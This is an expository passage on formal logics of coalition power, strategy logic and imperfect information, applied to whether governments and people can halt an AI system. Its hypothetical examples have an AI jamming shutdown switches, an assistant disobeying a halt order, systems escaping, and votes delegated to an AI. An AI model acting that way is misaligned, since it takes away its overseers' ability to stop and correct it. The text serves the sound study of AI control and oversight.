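| Everyone together can | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted | true | true | true | true |
| Some three can | ⟨exactly 3⟩ halted | true | true | true | false |
| Every majority can | [majority] halted | true | false | false | false |
| No single member can | ¬⟨exactly 1⟩ halted | true | false | true | true |

The last two claims are enough to distinguish majority rule, one ruler and two vetoes. "Some majority can" would not help, because all five governments together are a majority, so ⟨majority⟩ halted is true whenever ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted is. To add anything, the claim has to specify the size of the majority, as "some three can" does.

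The same problem affects a formula in the original article. Ågotnes and colleagues specify majority voting between two outcomes, ω1 and ω2. Every majority can select either outcome, no smaller coalition can select one, and one of the two must result. They write the last requirement as ⟨any⟩(ω1 ∨ ω2), where "any" is true of every coalition. But this formula means only that some coalition can ensure one of the outcomes, which already follows from the powers of majorities. The formula [any](ω1 ∨ ω2) is strong enough because it requires every coalition to have this ability, including the empty coalition, which can ensure only what happens on every run.

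Government i is a veto player for φ if no coalition without i can ensure φ, written ¬⟨excludes i⟩φ. This definition makes everyone a veto player for an outcome that no coalition can ensure, so Ågotnes and colleagues also define a stronger notion, which also requires that some coalition containing i can ensure φ. A coalition is minimal for φ if it can ensure φ and none of its proper subsets can.

Quantified coalition logic has the same expressive power as coalition logic, because with finitely many agents a formula can list the coalitions one by one, but its formulas can be much shorter. In plain coalition logic, "every majority can" takes ten clauses for five governments, one for each group of three, which also covers the larger majorities. For an assembly of 193 members, the size of the United Nations, the same method takes about 7 × 10^56 clauses. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that some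 formulas of quantified coalition logic become exponentially longer in plain coalition logic, however they are written.

### Who chooses the goal?

These formulas take φ as given. They leave out who decides that the system should halt, which some writers count as part of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, much as φ picks out a set of states in a model. Since foregone conclusions don't count, nobody controls the sunrise, and nobody controls the shutdown when the timer switches a system off whatever anyone does.

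Chin and colleagues name four requirements for control:

- Goal-setting: whoever is in control can set goals and change them later.
- A control loop: they can repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- Requisite variety, a term from cybernetics: they have enough capacity to counter the disturbances that come up.
- Goal alignment: the goals of the parts serve those of the whole and do not obstruct one another.

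ATL deals mainly with requisite variety, meaning whether the coalition has moves that can counter everyone else's. The basic logic does not represent what the members know, which sensing depends on, or their incentives, which alignment partly depends on. It also has nothing that corresponds to goal-setting.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it. The United States government set the goal of putting a person on the moon, and at its height the Apollo programme needed up to 400,000 workers. An ATL coalition able to ensure a landing would have to include the workers, because the landing depends on their moves, but most of them did not choose the goal. Conversely, all the left-handed people in the world form an ATL coalition, though they have never set a goal together.

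The gap between a group's power and its goals widens as the group grows. An individual sets goals in one mind. A coordinated group, such as a company or a state, contains smaller entities with their own goals, but it usually has a procedure for agreeing on common ones. According to Chin and colleagues, humanity has no central authority, has never stated its objectives and has no control loop that anyone designed. They say its goals arise as billions of people and many institutions influence one another. They allow that humanity can sometimes act as one. Their example of a working loop is the response to ozone thinning, in which people detected the problem, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban. They also suggest that the United Nations acted for humanity when it set its development goals. But they think humanity can also lose control gradually, as individuals and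 organisations each delegate a little more for sensible local reasons.

In the example of the five governments, suppose there are two vetoes and everyone except g1 wants to halt the AI. The system keeps running, but the five still have full control over it in Wang's sense, because they could halt it if g1 joined the others. "Humanity is in control" is then true in this model even though four of the five governments don't get what they want. If people disagree about φ, what H could do if united is a poor guide to what will happen.

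One response is to drop any assumption about which majority wants what, and to require that every majority be able to get its way:

[majority] halted ∧ [majority] ¬halted

This is true under majority rule and false under the other three. The claim itself includes a procedure for choosing goals, majority rule, which a state with a veto or an outvoted minority may reject. It also assumes there are only two options. With three or more, such as halting, restricting or continuing, each option may lose to another in a majority vote, and then "what the majority wants" is undefined.

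An AI system can also supply the goal. Chin and colleagues describe organisations that adopt AI-generated strategic plans as their stated objectives, and recommend that groups keep AI in an advisory role for high-level goals. If an institution adopts such a plan, its members still have the same moves as before, so the ATL model of the institution stays the same, as does the truth value of every formula about its powers.

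### Offices and the people who hold them

A government's members change when ministers resign or voters replace them, but in ATL a coalition is a fixed set of agents. In *Higher-Order Coalition Logic*, Boella, Gabbay and colleagues instead describe a coalition by a formula, and its members are all the agents who currently satisfy that formula. Agents can then have roles and relations to one another, and different agents may fill a role in different states.

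Suppose an inspector has the power to switch an AI system off. In ATL notation, with the coalition described by its role, there are two claims to make about this power:

- Office: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨{x : inspector(x)}⟩⟩X halted
- Person: ∀x(inspector(x) → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨x⟩⟩X halted)

The office claim means that at every point on every run, whoever is then the inspector can halt the system in the next round. The person claim means that the person who is inspector now will always be able to do so. Both claims combine the long-run operators of ATL with the descriptions of higher-order coalition logic, which covers only one round at a time. If Anna hands the office and its only key to Boris, the office claim can stay true while the person claim becomes false. If she leaves office with the key, the office claim becomes false and the person claim can stay true. Someone who says that "the government" controls an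 AI system presumably means the office claim, and would regard a former official with a working key as a security failure.

The office claim also covers vacancies. If nobody is the inspector, the description refers to the empty coalition, which can ensure a halt only if the system will halt anyway. So the claim is false if the post could ever fall vacant while the system is running.

Plans that outlast a term of office are harder to state. Suppose the inspector must arm a switch in one round and press it in the next to halt the system, and Boris replaces Anna in between. Neither has a strategy alone for halting the system. Anna and Boris have one as a coalition, but naming that coalition requires knowing the successor in advance. We can instead define the office's ability one round at a time, as the first section did for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F. The office can reach a halt if the system has already halted,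 or if its present holders can force a state from which its next holders can reach a halt. This definition assumes that the successor continues the plan.

The members of the human population also change. Boella and colleagues keep the set of agents the same in every state, as ATL does, so a model covering several generations has to include everyone who might be born, with a predicate for those who are alive. If H contains all of them, a joint strategy for H assigns moves to people who do not yet exist, and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩φ may be true only because later generations would finish what earlier ones began. Applying the formula to the people alive in each state is more cautious.

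Describing agents by their properties also helps when there are many AI systems to control. Boella and colleagues point out that a student who can make any one of his supervisors happy may be unable to make them all happy at once. Likewise, a regulator with one inspection team might be able to halt any given AI system in the next round but not all of them. If the regulator can halt them all, however, it follows that it can halt each one.

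### AI systems inside the institution

Many institutions now use AI systems for part of their work, so a modeller must decide whether those systems belong to the coalition. Suppose a minister orders a halt and the ministry's AI assistant, b, carries it out. If the modeller treats the ministry as a single agent, it can ensure a halt. If the modeller treats the minister and b as separate agents, ⟨⟨minister, b⟩⟩X halted is true but ⟨⟨minister⟩⟩X halted is false, because b could ignore the order.

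Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as an entity that sets goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. Such a system is an agent without being one of the people. A claim about human control should leave b out of H, since otherwise the joint strategy determines b's moves, and b's obedience is assumed when it is in doubt. If there is good evidence that b cannot disobey, the modeller can remove its disobedient moves, and the formula then holds for the minister alone. Counting b among the people is most misleading if b is a copy of the system that the ministry wants to halt, because the coalition then includes what it is meant to control.

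An organisation chart does not always show who has which moves. Chin and colleagues recount how Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of a massacre, with a slogan that came from a generative AI tool. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without sending it for approval. A model that gave each of the seven a veto over the slogan would have matched the official procedure but not the approvers' actual powers.

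Delegation can also change people's powers over time. In *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control*, van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2014) give a logic for such changes. They argue that fixed powers are unrealistic, because organisations delegate to avoid bottlenecks and agents may join or leave a running system. In their models, every fact is a true-or-false variable controlled by exactly one agent. The formula ◇_C φ means that C can make φ true by setting its own variables, provided nobody else changes theirs. This is weaker than ATL's notion of ability. Expressing the stronger notion requires a second operator, □_D φ, which means that φ stays true whatever D does with its variables. So ◇_C □_D φ means that C can make φ true in a way that D cannot undo.

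The new element is a transfer, written i ⇝_p j, in which agent i gives control of variable p to agent j. It is possible only if i controls p, and it leaves the value of p unchanged. Control is exclusive, so i no longer controls p after the transfer. Transfers can be combined into programs using sequences, choices, repetitions and tests. In one program in the article, an agent gives away its variables one at a time until the recipient can achieve a given goal. Van der Hoek and colleagues call the power to set variables first-order control, and the power to change who controls them second-order control.

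The logic can measure how much the five governments may delegate. Let v1 to v5 be their votes, and let "stop" be true when the votes are enough for a halt. Suppose that g1 and g2 let an AI system, a, cast their votes:

[g1 ⇝_v1 a ; g2 ⇝_v2 a] ◇_H □_a stop

Here the square brackets mean "after this program has run". Under majority rule the formula is true, because the other three governments can still outvote the AI. If one more government delegates its vote, people can no longer ensure a halt, and the AI alone can decide whether to halt. With two vetoes, people lose the power to halt as soon as g1 or g2 delegates, but they keep it if any two of the other three governments delegate. Under one ruler, whether people keep this power depends only on whether g1 delegates.

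In this logic, g1 cannot take its vote back. Only the AI can make the reverse transfer, a ⇝_v1 g1, and it could instead pass the vote to another system. The governments begin with second-order control over who votes, and they lose part of it with each vote they give away.

Real delegations often include a right of recall, which can preserve the delegating group's power. Suppose the AI casts g1's vote unless g1 switches on an override, in which case g1's own choice counts. g1 can still ensure either a yes or a no at every vote, so it has given up none of its power. This holds only if the override takes effect before the votes count and g1 still has people who can do the job. Chin and colleagues cite the payments company Klarna, which reported that an AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and sharply slowed its hiring, then committed to rehiring people after the quality of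 service fell. Klarna needed people it could rehire, and an institution whose last qualified staff had retired might have nobody to take the work back. Chin and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations give AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps and keep a fallback.

Even where people keep their power, it may be unclear who answers for what an AI-run institution does. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove an impossibility theorem about groups of people and AI agents that act together. They set four conditions for placing responsibility on individual agents:

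- an agent bears responsibility only for what it helped to cause;
- its responsibility does not exceed what it could foresee;
- for every type of outcome, at least one agent bears a substantial share;
- the shares add up to the whole.

No scheme can meet all four conditions if the group contains a feedback loop between people and AI agents and every AI agent is autonomous enough. Autonomy here combines how far an agent acts without human approval with how far it forms beliefs independently of its supervisors. Schemes that meet all four do exist below a computable threshold of autonomy.

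The theorem depends on a particular model of how agents choose their actions, and on the requirement that individual shares of responsibility cover everything. Courts relax that requirement when they hold several defendants jointly liable for an indivisible harm, and Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this precedent. The theorem also concerns accountability, and does not establish whether the people in the loop can halt the AI agents. An institution might be able to halt them and still have nobody to hold responsible for failing to do so.

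### Harms that a group could have prevented and no member could

Even without any AI system, a harm can occur for which no single agent is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, imagine two factories, A and B, on a river where 15 kg of a pollutant kills the fish. Each factory has 20 kg, and they decide simultaneously whether to dump it. If both dump, the fish die. Together the factories could have prevented this, but neither could have prevented it alone, because the other might still have dumped. In ATL terms, ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X alive is true at the start, while ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X alive and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X alive are false.

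Jiang and Naumov call an agent counterfactually responsible for a harm if the harm occurred and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A responsibility gap consists of the cases in which the harm occurs and no individual is responsible in this sense. With 20 kg each and simultaneous decisions, every case in which the fish die is in the gap, even when only one factory dumps. If A has 20 kg and B has 10 kg and both dump, only A is responsible, since the fish would have survived B's pollutant alone. If each has 10 kg and both dump, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by not dumping. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) treats cases like this last one, in which two or more agents are responsible for one outcome, as a separate problem.

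The gap narrows if the factories decide in sequence. Suppose each factory again has 20 kg and B decides after seeing what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because it knew it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, so B is not responsible. A is not responsible for their death either, because it could not have guaranteed their survival when B might have dumped later. But A is responsible for the gap, because by holding back it would have guaranteed that either the fish lived or B was responsible for their death. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. An agent has third-order responsibility if it could have prevented a case in which nobody has first-order or second-order responsibility, and higher orders are defined in the same way.

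Their theorem covers any number n of agents who each act once, in a fixed sequence, knowing the earlier choices. If the harm was avoidable and it occurs, at least one agent is responsible for it at order n or lower.

A vote among the five governments shows how this works. Suppose they decide by majority whether to halt a dangerous AI system, voting openly from g1 to g5, and that harm follows if the vote fails. There are 16 combinations of votes that fail:

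| Votes to halt | Combinations | Lowest order at which some government is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Two among g1 to g4, and none from g5 | 6 | first |
| One among g1 to g3, and none from g4 | 6 | second |
| None from g1, g2 or g3 | 4 | third |

In the first row, two others had already voted to halt when g5 voted, so g5 had the deciding vote. In the second row, g4 could not ensure a halt, but voting for one would have given g5 the deciding vote. In the last row, any of the first three governments could have voted to halt, which would have ensured that someone was responsible at a lower order. If all five had voted simultaneously, no government would have been responsible at the first order in any of the 16 cases, because none could have ensured a halt alone.

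The alternative is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest one that could have prevented the harm. Jiang and Naumov object that its members can then blame one another. Suppose three factories with 20 kg each decide in the order A, B, C. If A holds back and the other two dump, B and C are responsible as a group, but B alone has second-order responsibility. This singles out an individual, but for failing to ensure that someone would answer for the fish's death, which is a weaker failing than killing them. It isn't obvious that a court or the public would accept this as a substitute.

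A stricter requirement is that someone always be responsible at the first order, whatever the decision. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves, only an "elected dictatorship" meets this requirement. On every path through such a procedure, there is a point at which one agent can guarantee either outcome. This is compatible with the claim that no single member can halt the system at the outset. For example, the five governments could choose a duty officer by majority vote and let the officer decide. No government could guarantee a halt before the vote, but afterwards the officer could keep the system running against the wishes of all five. The result does not extend to three or more options. The paper gives a procedure with three possible outcomes in which one agent can block any particular outcome,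 so someone is always responsible, although nobody can guarantee any outcome at any stage.

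## What does strategy logic add?

The ATL formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted means that people have a joint strategy for halting the system, but it doesn't name the strategy. The rest of a formula can't refer back to it, for example to keep it in force, to give it to a second agent, or to express whether anyone would gain by abandoning it. Strategy logic (SL) has variables for strategies, much as algebra has variables for numbers. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman defined SL for two-player games in *Strategy logic* (2010). They explain in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic* (2026) that ATL covers only full cooperation and full opposition between agents, and that they wanted a logic for the cases in between. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues extended SL to any number of agents who move simultaneously in *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011).

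### Choosing a strategy and assigning it

SL adds three constructs to the temporal operators of LTL:

- ∃x φ: there is a strategy x for which φ is true.
- ∀x φ: φ is true for every strategy x.
- (i, x)φ: φ is true when agent i follows strategy x.

In strategy logic, assigning a strategy to an agent is called a binding. Choosing a strategy and binding an agent to it are separate steps, so two agents can follow the same strategy, and one agent can change strategy while the others keep theirs.

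The truth of a formula depends on an assignment, which gives the strategy each variable stands for and the strategy each agent follows. The formula ∃x φ is true if there is a strategy that makes φ true when assigned to x. The binding (i, x) makes agent i follow the strategy assigned to x. Once every agent has a strategy, only one run is possible, and the temporal operators describe that run.

The ATL formula ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩F halted translates into SL in three steps:

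1. (g1,x)(g2,y)(a,z) F halted: if the governments follow x and y and the AI follows z, the system halts at some point.
2. ∀z (g1,x)(g2,y)(a,z) F halted: x and y lead to a halt whatever strategy the AI follows.
3. ∃x ∃y ∀z (g1,x)(g2,y)(a,z) F halted: the governments have such a pair of strategies.

In the two-switch example, "always press switch 1" works for both x and y. Under the ATL truth condition the AI can make any moves, whereas in the SL formula it can follow any strategy. The two are equivalent because for every sequence of moves the AI might make, there is a strategy that produces it.

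### Who chooses first?

In the translated formula, people choose before the AI does. Reversing the order gives a different claim:

- People first: ∃x ∃y ∀z (g1,x)(g2,y)(a,z) F halted. Some human strategy works against every AI strategy.
- AI first: ∀z ∃x ∃y (g1,x)(g2,y)(a,z) F halted. For every AI strategy, some human strategy works.

The people-first formula is equivalent to ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩F halted, so it is false in the jamming variant, where the AI blocks one of the two switches in every round. The AI-first formula is true, because if the governments know the AI's strategy z, they know which switch the AI will block in the first round and can press the other one.

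The AI-first formula is equivalent to the ATL formula ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬halted, "the AI cannot keep itself running forever". That claim can therefore overstate human control, because it assumes people know the AI's whole plan before they make their own.

SL also allows quantifier orders in between. In ∃x ∀z ∃y (g1,x)(g2,y)(a,z) F halted, g1 commits first and only g2 can adapt to the AI. This is false in the jamming variant, because the AI can always block the switch that g1 presses, and g2 alone can't halt the system with the other switch. Both governments need to know which switch the AI will block.

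The governments don't need to know the AI's whole plan, however. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) adds an order of moves to the ATL operator. In its formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_P φ, the agents move in the order P in each round, and each sees the moves made before its own. In one of the paper's examples, which has the same structure as jamming, an agent b wins only by matching another agent's choice, so it can guarantee a win if it moves second but not if they move simultaneously. In the jamming case, ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩_(a,g1,g2) X halted is true and ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩_(g1,g2,a) X halted is false. A light showing which switch the AI has blocked in the current round would therefore let the governments guarantee that it halts, provided the AI could not change its choice afterwards.

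Newman and colleagues prove that, for the formulas of their logic, seeing the earlier agents' moves in each round is as good as knowing their entire strategies. They also show that for any order P, either the coalition can ensure φ in the next state or the agents outside it can ensure ¬φ, as in other games where agents take turns.

Foreknowledge matters more in SL formulas that compare several possible runs. Suppose that people, treated as a single agent h, first decide whether to deploy an AI system or shelve it, and that a deployed system then either produces a benefit or does harm. Consider this formula, which has no published source:

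∀z ∃x ∀y [(h,x)(a,z) G ¬harm ∧ ((h,y)(a,z) F benefit → (h,x)(a,z) F benefit)]

For every AI strategy z, people have a strategy x that avoids harm and also obtains the benefit if some human strategy y would obtain it. The formula is true because people can deploy the system if z leads to the benefit and shelve it if z leads to harm. But they make this decision before the AI has done anything, so they can't base it on the AI's moves. To choose correctly, they would need something like a perfect test of how the system will behave after deployment.

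Chatterjee and colleagues note that SL allows strategies that depend on another player's future choices in this way, which nobody could carry out. In *Dependences in Strategy Logic*, Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017) study several restrictions on what a strategy may depend on, and prove that the choice of restriction affects which formulas are true. If people in the deployment example may respond only to moves already made, the formula is false. Anyone who states a claim of control with a human strategy chosen after the AI's should therefore explain how people would learn what they need to know.

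The difference between the two orders in jamming also depends on strategies being deterministic. If the AI tosses a fair coin to decide which switch to block, governments that know its strategy know only the odds. In a given round, they do no better than if they had chosen first using a secret shared coin. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that deterministic strategies miss the essence of simultaneous moves, and recommend using SL either with deterministic strategies in games where players take turns or with randomised strategies in simultaneous games.

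### Which strategies stay in force?

A formula about lasting control usually has one ability nested inside another, as in the earlier formula for using a system without losing the switch, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(running ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted). Its translation into SL shows what happens to the first strategy:

∃x ∃y ∀z (g1,x)(g2,y)(a,z) G(running ∧ ∃x′ ∃y′ ∀z′ (g1,x′)(g2,y′)(a,z′) F halted)

The inner bindings give every agent a new strategy, so x, y and z no longer have any effect. This is suitable for modelling an option that people hold in reserve, but it can also imply that they have powers they could not use together.

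Suppose the switches work only once. Pressing them halts the system for one round, after which it restarts and nobody can halt it again. At the start, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted is true, because people can forever keep the ability to halt the system in the next round, though they can do this only by never pressing the switches. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga describe the same structure in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, using a single agent who wants to be able to use a shared resource whenever she needs it.

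They fix this by making strategies irrevocable. Once a strategy is chosen for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, the model keeps only the moves of C's members that the strategy allows. The formula inside the operator is evaluated in this reduced model, so an inner ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ cannot change the strategy. With the one-use switches, the nested formula becomes false, because a strategy of waiting forever never leads to a halt. Memory also begins to matter. People can make ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted true by waiting for one round and then pressing. A strategy based only on the current state cannot do this, because the system is in the same state in both rounds.

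The ATL reading is the better one for a power held in reserve, and Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga do not regard it as wrong. With irrevocable strategies, people could never "keep the system running forever and be able to halt it at every point", however good the switch, because a strategy that keeps the system running forever never halts it. ATL can also detect the one-use switches by itself, if the formula covers every run. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(running → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted) is false for these switches because on some runs people have already used them.

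Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, take a middle course. In their logic, agents keep following their strategies until the formula gives them new ones. They write the operator ⟨·C·⟩. An inner ⟨·H·⟩ lets people change their strategy, as in ATL, but an inner operator for anyone else leaves it in place. This makes a new kind of arrangement expressible in the two-switch example:

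⟨·g1,g2·⟩G(running ∧ ⟨·g1·⟩X halted ∧ ⟨·g2·⟩X halted)

The governments can keep the system running while each remains able to halt it alone in the next round, if g1 presses switch 1 and g2 presses switch 2 in every round. Their presses never match, so the system runs, but either government can halt it by pressing the other's switch instead. The corresponding ATL formula is false because neither government can guarantee a halt when the other may do anything. If both governments change switches at the same moment in an emergency, their presses again fail to match and the system keeps running.

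An AI can also commit itself to a strategy. In the jamming variant, ⟨·a·⟩G(running → ⟨·H·⟩X halted) is true, because if the AI always blocks switch 1, the governments can halt it at any time with switch 2. This is much weaker than human control, since it means only that the AI could behave in a way that leaves people able to stop it, and it could also behave otherwise.

The table compares the three readings, with the operators of each formula read in the way named at the top of the column.

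| Claim | Model | ATL | Irrevocable strategies | Strategy contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can keep the system running and always be able to halt it | Two switches | true | false | true |
| People can always keep the ability to halt it in the next round | One-use switches | true | false | true |
| The governments can keep it running while each could halt it alone | Two switches | false | false | true |
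| The AI can act so that people can always halt it while it runs | Jamming | false | true | true |

Strategy contexts are also useful for describing an institution with a standing policy. Laroussinie and Markey give the example of a server that controls access to a resource and needs a policy under which no two clients ever have access at the same time, but each client can eventually get access if it tries. ATL can't state this well, because an inner ⟨⟨client⟩⟩ would require the client to succeed even against a server that had dropped its policy, and an inner ⟨⟨server, client⟩⟩ would let the server break its policy to help the client. A body that gives several governments access to an AI system's controls, one at a time, would have to meet the same requirement.

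### Common rules and comparisons of speed

Because SL separates strategies from agents, it can require several agents to follow one rule:

∃x ∀z (g1,x)(g2,x)(a,z) F halted

This is true in the two-switch example, where both governments can follow the rule "always press switch 1". A common rule suits a large institution, which can give every member the same instruction, but it excludes any plan that needs different roles. With a common rule, the governments could not keep the system running while each was able to halt it alone. If both pressed the same switch, the system would halt, and if both waited, neither could halt it alone.

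Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, add common rules to ATL* along with comparisons between runs. Their logic, HyperATL*_S, attaches to each coalition operator a list of agents who must share a strategy, and gives the resulting run a name such as π. A formula can then relate several runs. One of their examples states that a team of robots can reach a target with a shared strategy at least as fast as they could with separate ones. Another states that coalition A can reach a goal ψ strictly sooner than coalition A′:

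⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ⟦A′⟧π′. (¬ψ_π′) U (¬ψ_π′ ∧ ψ_π)

Group A can reach ψ sooner than group A′ can guarantee if A has a joint strategy such that, for every run π that can result and every joint strategy of A′, some run π′ of A′'s strategy has still not reached ψ when π does. Beutner and Finkbeiner illustrate this with a scheduler and two workers. If the scheduler gives permission, work begins after one step when both workers ask to start and after two when only one asks. The scheduler and both workers can therefore start work sooner than the scheduler and one worker can guarantee.

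The same formula could measure how much an institution depends on an AI assistant, b. Let A be H plus b, let A′ be H alone, and let ψ be "halted". The formula is then true if people can halt a dangerous system sooner with the assistant's cooperation than they can guarantee without it. It is also true if people can ensure a halt only with the assistant, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted must be checked separately to tell whether losing the assistant would mean a delay or a loss of control.

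This formula compares two separate runs, whereas a race to halt a system before it escapes happens within a single run. ATL can already express people's ability to win that race as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(¬escaped U halted). As *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) explains, SL tests each combination of strategies against an LTL formula, which concerns one run at a time, so SL cannot compare runs. *Hyper Strategy Logic* (2024) extends SL to remove this limit.

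### Would any member gain by leaving the plan?

A joint strategy for a coalition may require a member to act against its own interests. SL can also require the strategy to be a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. ATL can't express this because it can't hold the other members' strategies fixed while one member tries an alternative.

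Mogavero and colleagues give a formula for the case where each agent i has a goal γi that it either achieves or does not. If i could achieve γi by switching to some other strategy w, then it must already achieve γi with its present one:

(∃w (i,w) γi) → γi

Adapted to two governments and an AI that may do anything, a claim that people can halt the system without any government having a reason to defect is:

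∃x ∃y ∀z (g1,x)(g2,y)(a,z) [F halted ∧ ((∃w (g1,w) γ1) → γ1) ∧ ((∃w (g2,w) γ2) → γ2)]

In the two-switch example, this is true if both governments want a halt, since both can press switch 1. It is false if g1 wants the system to run forever, because g1 could keep the system running by waiting. The formula ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩F halted is true in both cases because its truth doesn't depend on what the governments want.

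The formula has to include the condition "F halted". Even if both governments want a halt, waiting forever is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither can halt the system by changing its strategy alone. Laroussinie and Markey point out that equilibria in which every player fails can exist alongside others in which every player succeeds, so requiring only that an equilibrium exist is not enough.

They also express a stricter condition, a winning secure equilibrium, in which all the agents achieve their goals and none can harm another without harming itself. If both governments want a halt, pressing switch 1 together meets this condition. If g2 wants a halt but g1 achieves its goal whether or not the system halts, pressing together is still a Nash equilibrium, since g1 would gain nothing by waiting. But it is not secure, because g1 could defeat g2's goal by waiting and still achieve its own.

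## Does the coalition know enough to use its strategy?

In standard ATL, a coalition's strategy may depend on facts that none of its members can see. Suppose that only one of the two governments' switches works, that the wiring never changes, and that neither government knows which switch it is. As before, pressing a switch has an effect only if both governments press it in the same round, and the AI's moves have no effect. The governments can see whether the system is running or halted. This hidden-switch variant has no published source, though the semantics it uses do. The next state depends on the wiring:

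| | Switch 1 works | Switch 2 works |
|---|---|---|
| Both press 1 | halted | running |
| Both press 2 | running | halted |
| Anything else | running | running |

The model has two running states, one for each wiring, and ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩X halted is true in both. The same joint strategy, "press the switch that works", succeeds in both. The wiring is part of the state, so this is a valid strategy in ATL, but the governments can't follow it because they don't know which switch works.

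### Uniform strategies

To represent what agents can see, logicians add a relation ∼ᵢ for each agent i to the concurrent game structure. If q ∼ᵢ q′, then i cannot tell the states q and q′ apart. The agent must have the same moves available in both states. Otherwise, as Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga point out in *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games* (2015), it could tell the states apart by which moves it has.

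A uniform strategy chooses the same move in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. The situation is the current state for an agent without memory, and the whole history for an agent with perfect memory. Two histories look the same to the agent if they have the same length and their states look the same at every step.

"Press the switch that works" is not a uniform strategy for the governments, but "always press switch 1" is. Even so, allowing only uniform strategies does not make ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩X halted false. If switch 1 happens to work, "always press switch 1" halts the system, and if switch 2 works, "always press switch 2" does. The moves no longer depend on the hidden wiring, but the choice of strategy still does. Jamroga and Bulling, in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*, therefore distinguish two kinds of ability:

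- Objective ability: C has a joint uniform strategy that ensures φ from the actual state.
- Subjective ability: C has a joint uniform strategy that ensures φ from every state that C considers possible.

Subjective ability means knowing how to play. The governments have the objective ability to halt the system in the next round, but not the subjective ability, because no single pair of moves works under both wirings. If the standard ATL formula is true but a coalition lacks subjective ability, telling it the right fact would be enough to give it that ability. If the standard formula is false, no information about the state would help.

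A coalition can also lack subjective ability because a member can't rule out that the goal has already failed. In Jamroga and Bulling's example of the two robots and the carriage, the carriage is in position 0 and the robots want to keep it out of position 1. They have the objective ability to do this, since they succeed if both wait forever. But one robot can't tell position 0 from position 1, so as far as it knows, the carriage could already be in position 1, and then no strategy would achieve the goal. Similarly, people who can't rule out that an AI system has already escaped don't know how to keep it from escaping, however good their controls are.

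Uniformity restricts only the coalition. The agents outside it may still make any moves, so the formula is true only if the coalition's strategy works even against an AI that correctly guesses everything it doesn't know.

### Trying one switch and then the other

Without memory, the governments do not know how to halt the system, even with unlimited time. The two running states look the same to them, so each government makes the same move in every round, and that pair of moves can halt the system under only one of the wirings.

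With memory, they can press switch 1 in the first round and switch 2 in the second, which halts the system within two rounds under either wiring. The strategy is uniform because it depends only on the number of rounds so far. Under Jamroga and Bulling's definition, agents can count rounds even if nothing visible changes, because histories of different lengths never look the same to them. Real governments would need a clock and a common starting time. If both alternate between the switches but one starts a round late, they never press the same switch together.

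Trying both switches works here because the wiring is fixed. It would not work in the jamming variant, where the AI chooses again in every round which switch to block. Trying switches one by one can also be slow, since finding the one working switch among 1,000 may take 1,000 rounds.

Now suppose that if both governments press the wrong switch, the system escapes and nobody can ever halt it. Then no strategy works under both wirings, even with memory. The governments see the same things under either wiring until they first press the same switch together, so any uniform strategy that leads to a joint press has them choose the same switch for it under both wirings. That switch is the wrong one under one of the wirings. If they never press the same switch together, the system never halts.

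| Kind of ability | Halt in the next round | Halt eventually | Halt eventually, if a wrong press is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ATL | true | true | true |
| Objective | true | true | true |
| Subjective, without memory | false | false | false |
| Subjective, with memory | false | true | false |

If the governments choose at random, they can halt the system with probability 1/2 under either wiring. They needed a shared coin against jamming, but here each can toss its own coin in every round until they press the same switch, because pressing different switches does no harm.

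Bulling and colleagues give an example much like the fatal version. Frank, a prisoner, has learned the passwords for the guards at the two exits, but he does not know which password belongs to which guard, and a wrong password gets him arrested. He can still escape with the help of Charlie, an internal guard, who answers truthfully when Frank asks which guard is which. In the model, asking is a move that takes up a round.

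Memory matters for using such an answer as well as for trial and error. Jamroga and Bulling describe a man at a shooting gallery who knows that a rubber duck is in one of two cells. He can look into the cells, which close again a moment later, or shoot at one of them. He is so tired that he can follow only memoryless strategies. If he looks, he will know in the next moment how to hit the duck. But he has no single strategy that he knows will hit it, because under a memoryless strategy, if he looks now, he will look again when the cells close. An institution has a similar problem if its inspectors leave no record for the staff who operate the switch.

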